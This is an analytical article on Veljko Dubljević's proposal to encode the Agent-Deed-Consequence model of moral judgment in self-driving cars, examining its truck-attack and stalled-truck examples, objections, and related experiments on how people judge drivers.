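# Veljko Dubljević's proposal to implement the Agent-Deed-Consequence model in autonomous vehicles

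## The model and how the 2020 paper would encode it in a vehicle

The Agent-Deed-Consequence (ADC) model is a theory of how people make quick moral judgments. According to the theory, people evaluate the person acting, the act and the outcome, then combine the three evaluations into one verdict. Neuroethics researchers Veljko Dubljević, a philosopher at North Carolina State University, and Eric Racine developed the model and published it in 2014. In *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljević (2020) proposed that self-driving cars should make decisions using a functional equivalent of the model, instead of a rule that only counts deaths or only protects passengers. The paper is a philosophical argument and includes no algorithm, training data or vehicle test.

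### Utilitarian and selfish vehicles

The debate that Dubljević entered focused narrowly on whom a car should protect when a crash is unavoidable. In the 2020 paper's terms, a utilitarian vehicle would minimise the number of deaths in each collision. A selfish vehicle would protect its passengers and its owner's property first.

A set of surveys shaped much of the debate. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), published in *Science* the following year, reports six online studies that asked US residents about imagined crashes. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. Participants who imagined themselves in the car with a family member rated their likelihood of buying a car that minimises casualties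 at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that protects its passengers. The reported likelihood of buying was also lower for a car under a regulation requiring the sacrifice (median 21) than for an unregulated one (median 59).

Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma because each person does best by riding in a protective car while everyone else rides in a self-sacrificing one. They warned that a law requiring utilitarian cars could cause more deaths than it prevented if it discouraged people from adopting a safer technology. The survey answers concern hypothetical crashes whose outcomes were certain, and Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged that attitudes at the start of a new public issue might not last.

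Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) put the same kind of question to far more people in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Their website showed visitors a car heading for an unavoidable accident and asked them to choose between the outcome if it stayed on course and the outcome if it swerved. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of lives, the ages of the people and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

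Dubljević objects that work of this kind, modelled on the trolley problem (the thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram from five people onto one), reduces moral judgment to a binary choice. This is a fair description of the options visitors could click, but it is less fair to the content of the scenarios. Legal crossing is a matter of rules rather than outcomes, and some scenarios included criminals, though Awad and colleagues added such characters mostly to relieve the repetition. However, the nine factors did not include malicious intent, which Dubljević most wants a car to recognise. The complaint has also lasted. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Dubljević's own research group, describes a field that has increasingly moved from such dilemmas towards ordinary traffic.

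Awad and colleagues wrote that any attempt to devise AI ethics must be "at least cognizant of public morality". Dubljević quotes this with approval but draws a different conclusion from it. He argues that if public morality is the standard, designers should ask how people make moral judgments in general, since people consider more than the number of deaths.

In the paper, Dubljević compares his proposal only with utilitarian and selfish vehicles, which understates the alternatives. His overview of machine ethics lists Kantian rules, virtue ethics and an algorithm for autonomous vehicles that Leben built in 2017 on John Rawls's theory of justice.

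### Three evaluations and one judgment

People who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead, which psychologists call attribute substitution. In *The ADC of moral judgment*, Dubljević and Racine (2014) applied this idea to morality. How much praise or blame a situation deserves is hard to work out, so people rely on information that is easier to get: whether the agent seems virtuous or vicious, whether the deed is right or wrong, and whether the consequences are good or bad. Dubljević and Racine suggested that a separate unconscious process handles each of these, and they named the processes role-model entity, action analysis and consequence tallying. The results then rapidly combine into an intuitive judgment.

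Each evaluation corresponds to a tradition in moral philosophy. Virtue ethics focuses on character and intention, deontology on duties and prohibited acts, and consequentialism on the balance of harm and benefit. Dubljević and Racine argue that each theory appeals to people because it builds on a real part of ordinary judgment, but leads to strange conclusions when applied alone because it leaves out the other two parts.

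The notation is simple. A, D and C each take a positive or negative valence, and MJ stands for the moral judgment. The formula in the 2020 paper is

[A+], [D−], [C+] = [MJ+]

so that a good person who breaks a rule with a good result receives a favourable judgment. Dubljević (2015), in *An interesting time for the study of moral judgment and cognition*, worked through a real case of this type. In October 2002 police in Frankfurt held a man whom they suspected of kidnapping an 11-year-old boy. The officer in charge threatened him with serious pain unless he revealed where the child was. Dubljević codes the officer as A+, the threat as D− and the consequences, at the moment of decision, as unknown, which leaves the judgment unknown too. Suppose the suspect is guilty and the threat saves a life: the judgment becomes positive. Suppose he is innocent and the child dies: it becomes negative. The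 agent and the deed stay the same throughout.

Dubljević also separates high-stakes situations, which threaten life, from low-stakes ones, partly to correct a bias in research, which had tended to focus on dramatic cases although most moral judgment is mundane. The distinction also matters for the calculation, because people may weigh agent, deed and consequence differently when a life is at risk, as the 2018 experiment on the model suggested.

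The agent, deed and consequence can each be positive or negative, which gives eight combinations. The moral judgment is positive when all three are positive and negative when all three are negative. The other six combinations are mixed, and in *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) treated how people judge them as a question for experiment. They are cautious even where they give a formula, writing that people "may be more likely" to excuse bad consequences if the agent and the deed are good.

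No equation for combining the components accompanies the formulas. A weighted sum is the simplest candidate, and it makes the difficulty plain. Let a, d and c each equal +1 or −1, give them positive weights w_A, w_D and w_C, and call the judgment positive when

w_A·a + w_D·d + w_C·c > 0.

In every mixed case one component stands against the other two, so the verdict depends on whether that component outweighs the pair.

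| Agent | Deed | Consequence | Is the judgment positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | Yes |
| + | + | − | Yes, unless C outweighs A and D together |
| + | − | + | Yes, unless D outweighs A and C together |
| − | + | + | Yes, unless A outweighs D and C together |
| + | − | − | Only if A outweighs D and C together |
| − | + | − | Only if D outweighs A and C together |
| − | − | + | Only if C outweighs A and D together |
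| − | − | − | No |

The 2020 formula is in the third row, and it holds only if w_D is smaller than w_A + w_C. Someone who gives breaking the rule more weight than good character and a good outcome combined would reach [MJ−] from the same inputs. Equal weights would settle every row by majority, and all the formulas quoted here agree with a majority vote, but Dubljević does not propose that rule. A plain sum would also be inadequate if the components affect one another, as the 2018 experiment found they do. A theory of human psychology can leave these questions open because people can differ, but a car has to do one thing or the other.

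### Giving the car an agent, a deed and a consequence

Dubljević considers the objection to the whole project that moral understanding cannot be modeled on a computer and that nobody knows how to program a duty or an intention. Dubljević's reply is that "one doesn't" program them. Engineers can instead build functional equivalents, or what Dubljević calls "limited functional simulacra" of morality. A functional equivalent is a state that plays the same role in controlling the car that a duty or an intention plays in a person's judgment, whether or not the car understands anything. For example, a car can stop at a red light without feeling obliged to.

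This adequately answers the worry about understanding, but it depends on each stand-in matching the real thing closely enough for the car's verdicts to resemble human ones. Dubljević's three stand-ins differ considerably in how well they do that.

The deed is the easiest component to encode. Autonomous vehicles already follow traffic law, and Dubljević counts this as a working D-component. It covers only legal duties, so the scheme leaves out promises and courtesies that no statute requires.

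For the consequence component, Dubljević suggests avoidance algorithms that use facial recognition to limit the number of people hurt in a collision. Counting people requires only software that can detect them, which is easier than telling faces apart. A utilitarian vehicle would minimise nearly the same quantity, so anything distinctive about how an ADC vehicle behaves in a crash must come from the deed and, above all, the agent.

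To encode the agent, Dubljević borrows Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a military technology. Its usual form is a radio exchange: one craft sends a query, a transponder on the other detects it and transmits a reply, and the reply marks the sender as friendly. Dubljević would carry the categories over to the road as follows:

- "friend" (A+) for everyone in traffic who appears to be obeying the law;
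- "neutral" or "unknown" (A?) for people or vehicles breaking the law harmlessly;
- "enemy" (A−) for those doing considerable harm, by ramming pedestrians or by a hit-and-run, whom vehicles might need to detain, harmlessly if possible.

Another tag, "malfunctioning", would mark a vehicle that has broken down, such as a truck stalled on a country road. A footnote adds the assumption that every vehicle, autonomous or not, would need a transponder to be registered.

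Military experience suggests that this borrowed approach has a limit. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, observed in *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993) that question-and-answer systems "really only identified friends". A failure to answer is weak evidence that a target is an enemy, and the armed services expected to have to combine information from many sources to identify one. The problem is worse on a road, because an attacker's truck would carry a properly registered transponder and answer every query as a friend. The "enemy" tag therefore has to come from another source, which in Dubljević's example of a terrorist truck attack is the surrounding cars. They detect the truck's repeated dangerous lawbreaking and transmit the information to one another.

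The agent tag therefore records conduct, whereas the agent-component in the psychological model stands for character and intention. The psychological model separates the agent from the deed so that it can represent a good person doing something wrong. Cecchini and colleagues give the example of a driver rushing an injured passenger to hospital, whom observers may well judge A+. If that driver broke the speed limit without hurting anyone, a car using the 2020 tags would classify the driver as neutral or unknown, because it would only have information about the lawbreaking. Since the encoding infers A from D and C, the three components lose some of the independence that gave the formula its purpose.

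The formula concerns a single actor, that actor's deed and its results. NC State University's press release for the paper, *What Ethical Models for Autonomous Vehicles Don’t Address*, gives the example of a driver who runs a red light to get out of the way of a speeding ambulance and so avoids a collision. The driver's intention is good, the deed is bad and the outcome is good. In the proposed vehicle, however, the agent tag describes other road users, while the deed is the car's own. Dubljević writes that cars would not break the law to avoid the terrorists' truck because [A−] and [D−] are both unacceptable, but the A− belongs to the terrorists and the D− to the car's swerve. That may be a sensible way to program a car, but it differs from the judgment that the psychological model describes, so evidence for the model does not automatically carry over to it.

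The remaining tags raise smaller problems. A? gives the agent-component a third value, which makes twelve combinations instead of eight, and Dubljević gives no rule for the four that contain it. "Malfunctioning" describes the state of a machine and has no valence. In the stalled-truck case, it lets the cars behind cross a no-passing line, as an exception to a traffic rule.

### Written rules, learned rules and the hybrid

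How a machine should acquire its ethics is a separate question from what those ethics contain. The subtitle of Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality* (2005) gives the usual terms for the approaches as top-down, bottom-up and hybrid. A top-down designer writes the rules in advance, a bottom-up designer lets the machine learn them from data or experience, and a hybrid approach combines the two.

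Dubljević opts for a hybrid approach in one sentence and a footnote. The sentence presents the ADC model "as the basis for machine learning in an AI hybrid approach". In the footnote, he says that hybrids combine the strengths of rigid programming and pure machine learning while avoiding the difficulties of both, and he supports this with two quotations. In the first, from *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007), Wallach observes that engineers building complex automata typically analyse from the top, assemble from the bottom and adjust when the system fails. This describes ordinary engineering practice more than it gives a reason to expect better ethics from it. The second, from Bringsjord and colleagues, taken by itself describes a top-down approach, since they say that implementation must begin with a code of ethics written in a natural language, which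 someone then translates into formal logic.

In an earlier footnote, Dubljević argues against relying on machine learning alone. He writes that it makes learned ethical rules opaque and transparency impossible, and that racist chatbots show how hard it is for a system to tell ethical generalisations from unethical ones. The objection still applies to a hybrid system, but how strongly depends on which part the machine learns. If learning only set the three weights, anyone could read and dispute them. But if a neural network decided from camera footage whether a driver deserved an A−, the most contentious part of the scheme would be opaque.

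In a third footnote, Dubljević stays neutral between classical systems (which manipulate explicit symbols), neural networks, and networks simulated on a classical machine. In his view, the vehicle only has to be able to encode the model, and the problem is still getting people to agree on a specific code.

The paper comes closest to describing a method when Dubljević suggests that further empirical work could establish how much moral weight people give each component in different situations, and that designers could use the data when they put ethics codes into vehicles. The vignettes of the ADC research, short scenarios that participants judge, suit such work because each comes in eight versions, one for every combination of valences. Researchers can estimate how much the deed counts by comparing the ratings of versions that differ only in the deed, then do the same for the agent and the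 consequence. The result would be an average over survey respondents, and someone would still have to decide whether a car should follow that average where people disagree.

The 2020 paper does not give a full design. It includes no values for the weights, and formal versions of the model for machines came only later. It does not describe how the system would learn, including what examples it would train on, who would label them, and what would count as an error. It also gives no method for resolving conflicts between the two halves of the hybrid, as when a written rule forbids crossing the line and the learned weights favour crossing it. The vehicle would also need a way to tell high stakes from low, which human drivers do, in Dubljević's words, "with the use of intuition". Dubljević calls for surveys of public attitudes and for tests in simulation before such cars share the road. The paper's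 main traffic case assumes, for the sake of argument, that engineers have already programmed all of this into the vehicles.

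## The paper's two traffic cases and its philosophical defence

### The truck attack

Dubljević's main argument against utilitarian and selfish vehicles is that attackers could exploit them. The example is based on the 2016 Bastille Day attack in Nice, in which a man drove a 19-tonne cargo truck into crowds for five minutes and almost two kilometres, killing 86 people and injuring 458. Dubljević imagines a similar stretch of road with pedestrians, ordinary cars and autonomous vehicles, where five terrorists in a truck ram the pedestrians and drive head-on at the autonomous vehicles. Dubljević uses "terrorist" to mean anyone who deliberately targets civilians, whatever their ideology.

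Each autonomous vehicle in the truck's path can either collide with it or swerve into a pedestrian. For a selfish vehicle carrying one passenger, Dubljević counts one death and $100 of damage if it hits the pedestrian, and one death and $20,000 of damage if it hits the truck. For a utilitarian vehicle, he counts one death if it hits the pedestrian and five if it hits the truck. Both vehicles hit the pedestrian, so the attackers could make autonomous vehicles do some of the killing by driving at one after another.

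Vehicles using the ADC model would respond in stages:

1. For the first couple of seconds they try to avoid all casualties, as human drivers and utilitarian vehicles would.
2. They register that the truck keeps breaking the law in ways that threaten life, tag it as negative (A−) and transmit this to other vehicles.
3. Vehicles without passengers stop swerving out of the truck's way if swerving would break the law.
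4. Vehicles with passengers no longer let the five attackers' lives outweigh a pedestrian's.
5. Empty vehicles might also form a roadblock, since detaining the attackers and saving lives matters more than keeping traffic moving.

Dubljević likens the roadblock to the actions of the motorcyclist in Nice who tried to board the truck but had to jump off when the driver tried to shoot him. He adds that vehicles would do this better than people because they would not panic or fear for their own safety.

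The fourth step could mean either that five attackers' lives cannot outweigh one pedestrian's, or that the attackers' lives have no weight at all. On the second reading, a vehicle might kill all five to avoid hitting a fence.

The case against the utilitarian vehicle is weaker than it looks, partly because it depends on there being five attackers in the truck and on the collision killing all of them. The attack in Nice had one attacker, and a utilitarian vehicle has no reason to choose one pedestrian's death over one attacker's. The collision might not kill the attackers either. Suppose a 1.5-tonne car meets a 19-tonne truck head-on at a combined speed of 100 km/h and the two stick together. By conservation of momentum, the truck's speed changes by about 7 km/h and the car's by about 93 km/h. The attackers would probably survive, so an empty utilitarian car should choose the collision. In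 NC State University's press version, the five attackers are in a car, which makes five deaths more plausible.

The bigger problem is that Dubljević's utilitarian vehicle treats each collision separately and ignores what the truck will do next. Suppose that yielding kills one pedestrian and leaves the attackers free to kill k more people, while colliding kills the five attackers and ends the attack. The totals are 1 + k and 5. A vehicle that counts later deaths therefore collides when

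1 + k > 5,

which means when it expects at least five more victims. If a collision kills the attackers but has only a probability p of stopping the truck, the condition becomes pk > 4. At the start of an attack as deadly as the one in Nice, k would be about 85, and a 5% chance of stopping the truck would be enough.

Dubljević concedes in a footnote that a more complex utilitarian design might do better, but says he knows of no work on utilitarian vehicles that takes malicious intent or the difference between high and low stakes seriously. That may have been a fair criticism of the literature in 2020, but it is a weak objection to utilitarianism itself, which has always counted later deaths.

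The footnote thanks the philosopher William Bauer, a colleague at the same university, who had proposed a different utilitarian machine. In *Expanding Nallur's Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, Bauer (2020) describes a machine that first applies ready-made rules. It calculates which action would produce the most happiness only if no rule settles the case and it has enough time and information, and it can keep the result as a new rule. A rule against steering at pedestrians would settle the truck case before the machine counted the people at risk. Bauer does not discuss attacks. *Moral Challenges for Bauer's Project of a Two-level Utilitarian AMA* (2022) questions whether either his machine or a rival based on virtue ethics could reach a satisfactory level of morality.

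A suitable non-utilitarian rule was also available. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who do not. On a natural reading, a car following this rule could not swerve onto the pavement to save itself or the truck, whoever was in the truck. Dubljević cites an article about the commission's code, but his comparison does not include a vehicle that follows the code.

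The ADC vehicles also have an advantage unrelated to their ethics, because only they share information. Utilitarian vehicles that received the same warning would also have good reason to form a roadblock.

An ADC vehicle still differs from a utilitarian vehicle that counts later deaths, because it treats malice as mattering in itself and not only as a sign that more people will die. The two vehicles would therefore choose differently once the danger has passed. Suppose the truck has hit a barrier and cannot move, and a skidding car must strike either the cab with the five attackers inside or one bystander. The utilitarian car would hit the bystander, and the ADC car would hit the cab. Many people would probably side with the ADC car, but the paper gives no argument for this verdict, since in its example the attack is still going on.

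### Problems with the "enemy" tag

Every stage of the ADC response after the first depends on tagging the right vehicle. The difficulties below follow from the design and do not come from a published critic.

Because the vehicles infer the tag from lawbreaking and harm, they would give a truck driver who has a seizure and drives into a crowd the same tag as an attacker. A bystander who learned of the seizure would stop blaming the driver, but the surrounding cars would already have given the driver's life less weight. The "malfunctioning" tag would not help, because nothing is wrong with the truck.

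Attacks are also so rare that even a very accurate detector could tag more innocent drivers than attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 10,000 vehicles that hit a pedestrian is attacking, and that the system tags every attacker but also one in 1,000 of the rest. Out of 10,000 collisions, it would tag one attacker and about ten innocent drivers. Waiting for a second or third collision would remove most of these mistakes, but there would be more victims before the vehicles reacted.

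Someone could also fake the tag. A hacked car that broadcast a false warning could make other vehicles refuse to swerve for an innocent driver, or box the driver in. This would give malicious people a new weapon, the danger the proposal is supposed to remove. Dubljević considers sabotage in one place, where he suggests an override to stop stranded people picked up by an empty vehicle from taking control of it, but he does not discuss false tags. The German commission considered automated driving justifiable only if attacks on the system could not do enough harm to permanently shatter public confidence in road transport.

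The tag also applies to a whole vehicle rather than to the individuals inside it. If the attackers had hijacked a bus, cars that disregarded the lives on board would disregard the hostages too. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving cites the German Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment on the Aviation Security Act, a law that had allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked planes. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims, because doing so reduces them to mere instruments. An ADC vehicle could respect this principle only if it could tell hostages from attackers, and the proposed tags give it no way to do so.

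The legal position is unclear even for the attackers. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving says that a vehicle facing an unavoidable choice between human lives must not weigh them by personal characteristics. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022) point out in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* that the law does not define these characteristics or say whether a vehicle may hit someone because they broke traffic rules. They doubt that obeying the law in a given situation is comparable to age or ethnicity. If it is not, the tag might be lawful, but they think the public sector, not companies, should settle such questions.

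Mandatory transponders could let the authorities track drivers, and vehicles would automatically report hit-and-run drivers to the police. The German commission called complete connectivity and central control of traffic ethically questionable unless it could safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of vehicles. Dubljević does not weigh the financial cost of universal transponders or their effect on privacy.

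### The stalled truck

Dubljević raises the objection that it would be wasteful to build all this for attacks that hardly ever happen. He replies that the system would also help with everyday problems, including hit-and-run collisions, which he considers the moral situation autonomous vehicles are most likely to encounter.

Dubljević's example of a low-stakes problem is a freight truck that has stalled on a country road with a no-passing line in the middle. Human drivers see at once that little is at stake and go round it. He says utilitarian vehicles would wait behind it endlessly because no lives are in danger, and cause a needless traffic jam. ADC vehicles would receive the "malfunctioning" signal from the truck's transponder and cross the line if this would cause no immediate harm. In the best case, they would also tag the people from the truck as friendly, and an empty vehicle could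 take them to the next settlement.

The utilitarian vehicle seems to have no reason to wait behind the truck. If its ethics only minimise deaths in collisions, they don't apply when no collision is imminent, and the rest of the software decides what to do. If it is utilitarian in the ordinary sense, it treats the delay as a bad consequence and drives round. The rule against crossing the line is what keeps it behind the truck. The ADC vehicle has the same rule as its D-component, so it also needs a reason to break that rule.

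The rule would only need an exception that lets a car cross the line to pass a stationary vehicle when the other lane is clear. Britain's Highway Code already has a similar exception for human drivers. The exception does not depend on anyone's character, and the "malfunctioning" tag does not describe anyone's character either. Relying on the transponder may even make matters worse, because a car would keep waiting behind a fallen tree, which has no transponder, or a truck whose dead battery stopped it from transmitting. Cameras and other sensors would detect both.

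The strongest argument for a moral model here is that nobody can list every exception in advance. A car that could weigh a harmless breach of the rules against a long delay might cope with obstacles its programmers had not thought of. This is an advantage over a fixed list, but the car could gain it just by weighing deeds against consequences, without tagging anyone.

Reporting a hit-and-run does not need the full model either. The car has to recognise what happened and send a message, but it does not have to weigh agent, deed and consequence to decide how to drive. The reply therefore shows that a communication network would be useful more often than once in a decade. But the reply defends the model with the everyday cases that need the model least. The agent-component makes the most difference in the rare case.

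### Disagreement about morality

People who cannot agree on a moral theory within one country seem unlikely to agree on an international standard for vehicles. Dubljević has two replies. One is that cars cross borders even though countries differ over which side of the road to drive on. So vehicles could follow different codes in different places, but the comparison is limited. Driving on the left is a convention that works as well as driving on the right, provided everyone nearby does the same, and nobody thinks the British are wronging anyone by it. But people who disagree about whether a car may kill one person to save five think the other side is making a moral mistake.

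Dubljević's more interesting reply is that people disagree mainly about the ultimate basis of morality and much less about practical questions. He argues that the ADC model can use this practical agreement because it draws on the intuitions behind three moral theories without adopting any of them. His examples of such agreement are the principles of biomedical ethics in the United States and Germany's ethics code for automated driving. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission that wrote the code, reported that "in most questions, a consensus in practical matters could be reached".

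The German example supports Dubljević up to a point. According to TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the commission's fourteen members, who included philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates, agreed on twenty rules after ten months of work. Under these rules, for instance, cars should put human life before animals and property, and should never choose between people by age or sex.

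However, their agreement ended at roughly the kind of case the truck attack presents. The commission held that choices between one life and another depend too much on the specific situation to standardise, and that nobody can program them in an ethically unquestionable way. It refused to let cars sacrifice one person to save several. When several people are already in immediate danger, it found it reasonable to save as many innocent people as possible, but its members did not reach full consensus on this and it called for further study. TUM headed an interview with Lütge "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies". So the best example of practical consensus includes considerable doubt about programming the kind of decision Dubljević wants the model for.

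Combining three theories does not remove the dispute between them either. Someone with utilitarian sympathies can accept the ADC model and give most of the weight to the consequence, while someone with Kantian sympathies gives it to the deed. They may then still disagree about the mixed cases. The 2018 experiment with philosophers and lay people has some bearing on whether people's weights differ this much.

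### From how people judge to how they ought to judge

The last objection in the paper is that the ADC model describes how people make moral judgments, not how they should. This objection traces back to David Hume's point that facts alone do not establish what anyone ought to do. Dubljević accepts that Hume's point has been useful against bad arguments, such as the claim that women should earn less than men because they do earn less, but he thinks it goes too far if it excludes all evidence about human beings from ethics.

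In support, Dubljević appeals to the principle, usually credited to Immanuel Kant, that "ought implies can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. His example is a supposed duty of men to give birth for the sake of gender equality, which biology rules out. Facts can therefore matter to ethics. He then argues that, because people do judge in line with the ADC model and the model includes the intuitions behind three major theories, it should be presumed normatively sound unless critics provide evidence that it is not.

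The principle is too weak to support this argument. It implies that people have no duty to do what they cannot do, but not that they ought to do what they can do or already do. People can judge by agent, deed and consequence, but they can also decide by counting deaths or tossing a coin. The unequal pay that Dubljević condemns passes the same test, since employers can pay women less. Besides, the relevant limits are the vehicle's. Even if people could not help judging as the model describes, engineers could still write a different rule for a car.

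The presumption is a separate and better argument. Moral philosophers routinely treat widely shared intuitions as evidence, so fitting many of them counts in a model's favour. NC State University quotes Dubljević's example of people who lied to Nazis to protect Jews. Most people think that lying is bad and also that these people did something good. A model that yields both judgments is more attractive than one that forbids every lie, but this is because the judgments seem correct on reflection, not just because they are common.

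Other common intuitions are harder to defend. Visitors to the Moral Machine website strongly preferred to spare the young over the old, but the German commission strictly prohibited cars from making that distinction. If popularity created a presumption in favour of the ADC model, it would create one for age discrimination as well. Evolutionary debunking arguments give a more general reason for doubt, since they hold that natural selection shaped moral beliefs in ways that may have little to do with whether they are true. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that such arguments raise foundational problems for attempts to align AI with human values. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) ask designers how a system can reflect valid ethical principles, and a survey of the principles people already use would not answer that question.

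Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević (2024) later offered a more careful defence in *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions*. They define a moral intuition as a moral judgment that comes automatically and with considerable confidence, which distinguishes it from a guess or a personal preference. Researchers would first collect such intuitions in experiments designed to reduce bias, then look for principles and arguments that justify the results, rather than build ordinary judgments straight into machines. They would leave the remaining conflicts to democratic politics.

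Cecchini and colleagues raise the obvious objection themselves, which is "garbage in, garbage out". If people's intuitions are racist or misinformed, a machine that follows them will reproduce those faults. They propose improving the conditions in which people judge. Experimenters can warn participants that the wording of a problem may sway them, or tell them that the question is controversial, which reduces overconfidence. Showing them images that contradict a stereotype can weaken prejudice, at least for a while. Cecchini and colleagues also cite evidence that cultures everywhere approve of cooperative behaviour, such as sharing resources fairly, and they expect people making moral judgements to look for solutions that accommodate others. This gives evolution a more favourable role than it has in the debunking arguments, although people who cooperate within their own group may still treat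 outsiders badly.

Deciding what counts as a bias is already a moral decision. Cecchini and colleagues accept this, saying that some basic norms are unavoidable and that they prefer those of liberal democracy and scientific practice to arbitrary ones. This is reasonable, but it means that the intuitions no longer justify themselves, since they are filtered by standards such as equal respect for persons. The 2024 approach deals with the gap between "is" and "ought" much better than the appeal to Kant does, because it adds moral premises openly.

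The ADC model also has a smaller role in the 2024 paper. In the 2020 paper it is the basis of the vehicle's code, while in 2024 it is one of several psychological theories that could help explain why intuitions differ. When Cecchini and colleagues apply the model to a self-driving car, the agent component (A) refers to the car's own driving style and reliability, whereas the 2020 tags described the other people on the road.

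Cecchini and colleagues use the term "reasonable intuition conflicts" for disagreements that would remain even after bias was removed and reasons were sought. One of their examples is the choice between a future of shared public vehicles and one of private cars. How much an attacker's life should count against a pedestrian's could well be another such conflict. If so, on their view the question should be decided politically, and a manufacturer could not settle it by citing the ADC model.

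## Experiments on how people judge drivers

Dubljević's proposal relied on experiments that did not involve driving. In the 2020 paper, Dubljević says that a study of 152 professional philosophers and 1,314 lay people "empirically confirmed" the ADC model. In that study, published in 2018, Dubljević and colleagues asked about a man who might have syphilis and a passenger on a hijacked plane. Experiments with traffic scenes followed in 2025 and 2026, and their results differ considerably from one another.

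### The 2018 experiments

In the low-stakes story, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. The man has either been loyal to his wife or cheated on her (A), either tells her the truth or lies (D), and turns out to be either healthy or ill (C). In the high-stakes story, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect the other passengers or to keep the jewels (A), either calms the thief or cripples him (D), and the pilot and passengers either survive or die (C).

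Participants rated the man's behaviour from 1 (not at all morally acceptable) to 10. In the first experiment, 525 people recruited online each judged all eight versions of the syphilis story. In the second, 786 people each judged only one version of each story, so they could not compare versions.

All three components affected the ratings in both stories, but their order of importance differed. In the second experiment, telling the truth about the syphilis raised the average rating by 4.17 points, while loyalty raised it by 2.05 and good health by 1.21. In the plane story, survival raised it by 2.93 points, calming the thief by 1.46 and a good motive by only 0.50. These results do not establish that consequences matter more when lives are at risk, because there was only one story of each kind and the two differed in much more than their stakes.

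The effect of one component could also depend on another. Honesty improved the loyal husband's rating by 2.3 points more than the unfaithful husband's. On the plane, calming the thief changed the rating by about a point less when everyone survived.

Under the 2020 formula, a good agent, a bad deed and a good outcome produce a favourable judgment. Adding up the coefficients from the second experiment gives a rating of about 8.3 for the well-meaning passenger who cripples the hijacker and saves everyone, and about 4.3 for the loyal husband who lies and turns out to be healthy. If a rating below the scale's midpoint of 5.5 counts as unfavourable, the formula works for the hijacking but fails in the everyday story. Sattler, Dubljević and Racine (2023), in *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, similarly found that when the deed was bad, neither the agent nor the consequences appeared to affect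 the moral judgment. This is a difficulty for the proposal, because the car is supposed to break minor rules for good reasons.

In NC State's *Study Offers Insight Into How People Judge Good From Bad*, Dubljević says that philosophers and the general public made moral judgments in similar ways. But the philosophers took part only in a pretest, where they rated separately whether the agent, the deed and the outcome were bad. The article does not compare the two groups' overall judgments.

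The lay participants filled in a questionnaire about how much intentions, duties and outcomes matter to them, which provides some evidence on whether people with different moral theories weigh the components differently. Three of the 18 possible effects of these preferences on the weights were statistically significant. The clearest was in the hijacking, the situation closest to the truck attack, where people who cared more about consequences also gave survival more weight.

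### The case for everyday traffic scenes

In 2020 Dubljević told NC State University that the earlier experiments had presented information only in writing, and that researchers needed to confirm the findings with more immediate media such as virtual reality. *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios* (Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević, 2023) explains how to do this and why researchers should stop relying on trolley dilemmas.

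Their first complaint is that these dilemmas set a rule against an outcome and ignore the driver's character. Their second is that the dilemmas are unrealistic. People may find them funny, and are then unlikely to react as they would to real deaths. The dilemmas also leave out the ordinary decisions that make up most driving. Those decisions matter because every car running the same software repeats them, and because serious crashes often begin with minor lapses. A system trained only on emergencies might not recognise repeated lane changes without signalling as a warning sign.

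This is a good reason to study ordinary driving as well, but it does not show that dilemmas give wrong answers about emergencies. Virtual reality does not necessarily change people's answers either. Cecchini and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier comparison that found no significant differences between text, desktop video and virtual reality when people chose whom to sacrifice.

The 2023 plan had six everyday scenes, each in eight versions. In one scene, a driver approaches a stop sign, stops or fails to stop, and does or does not collide with a truck. The scenes were meant to convey character through driving style, such as whether the driver tends to help or harm others on the road. Cecchini and colleagues justified this on ethical grounds, arguing that people in traffic deserve to be judged as drivers or pedestrians, not by their private morality, occupation or gender. They tried the scenes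 on 125 people. NC State's *To Help Autonomous Vehicles Make Moral Decisions, Researchers Ditch the ‘Trolley Problem’* describes plans to recruit thousands of participants and then use the data to create algorithms for vehicles. The experiments that followed were much smaller and conveyed character very differently.

### Philosophers and the school run

In *Morality on the road* (2025), Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues ran the first test of the model on traffic, using written vignettes. Their 274 participants all had at least a master's degree in philosophy. The researchers expected philosophers to hold definite moral theories, which would make any effect of theory easier to detect.

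Each participant read one version of each of two stories. In the first, a caring or abusive parent is running late while driving a child to school. The parent stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat the red, and gets the child there on time or has a minor accident. In the second, a man who is compassionate or resentful towards a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the animal hospital. He obeys or ignores a stop sign, and arrives safely or causes an accident.

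The average rating was 2.7 points higher when the driver obeyed the rule, about 2.1 points higher when the driver was good, and 1.1 points higher when the outcome was good. Pflanzer and colleagues also estimated how much of the variation in ratings each factor explains, reporting an ω² of 0.098 for the deed, 0.051 for the agent and 0.038 for the consequence. By their benchmarks, the effect of the deed is medium and the other two are small.

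However, the cat story produced no reliable effects when they analysed it alone, so they repeated the tests with only the school-run story. All three components were again significant, with ω² of 0.15 for the agent, 0.12 for the deed and 0.04 for the consequence. The evidence that all three matter in traffic therefore comes mainly from this one story about a parent at a traffic light.

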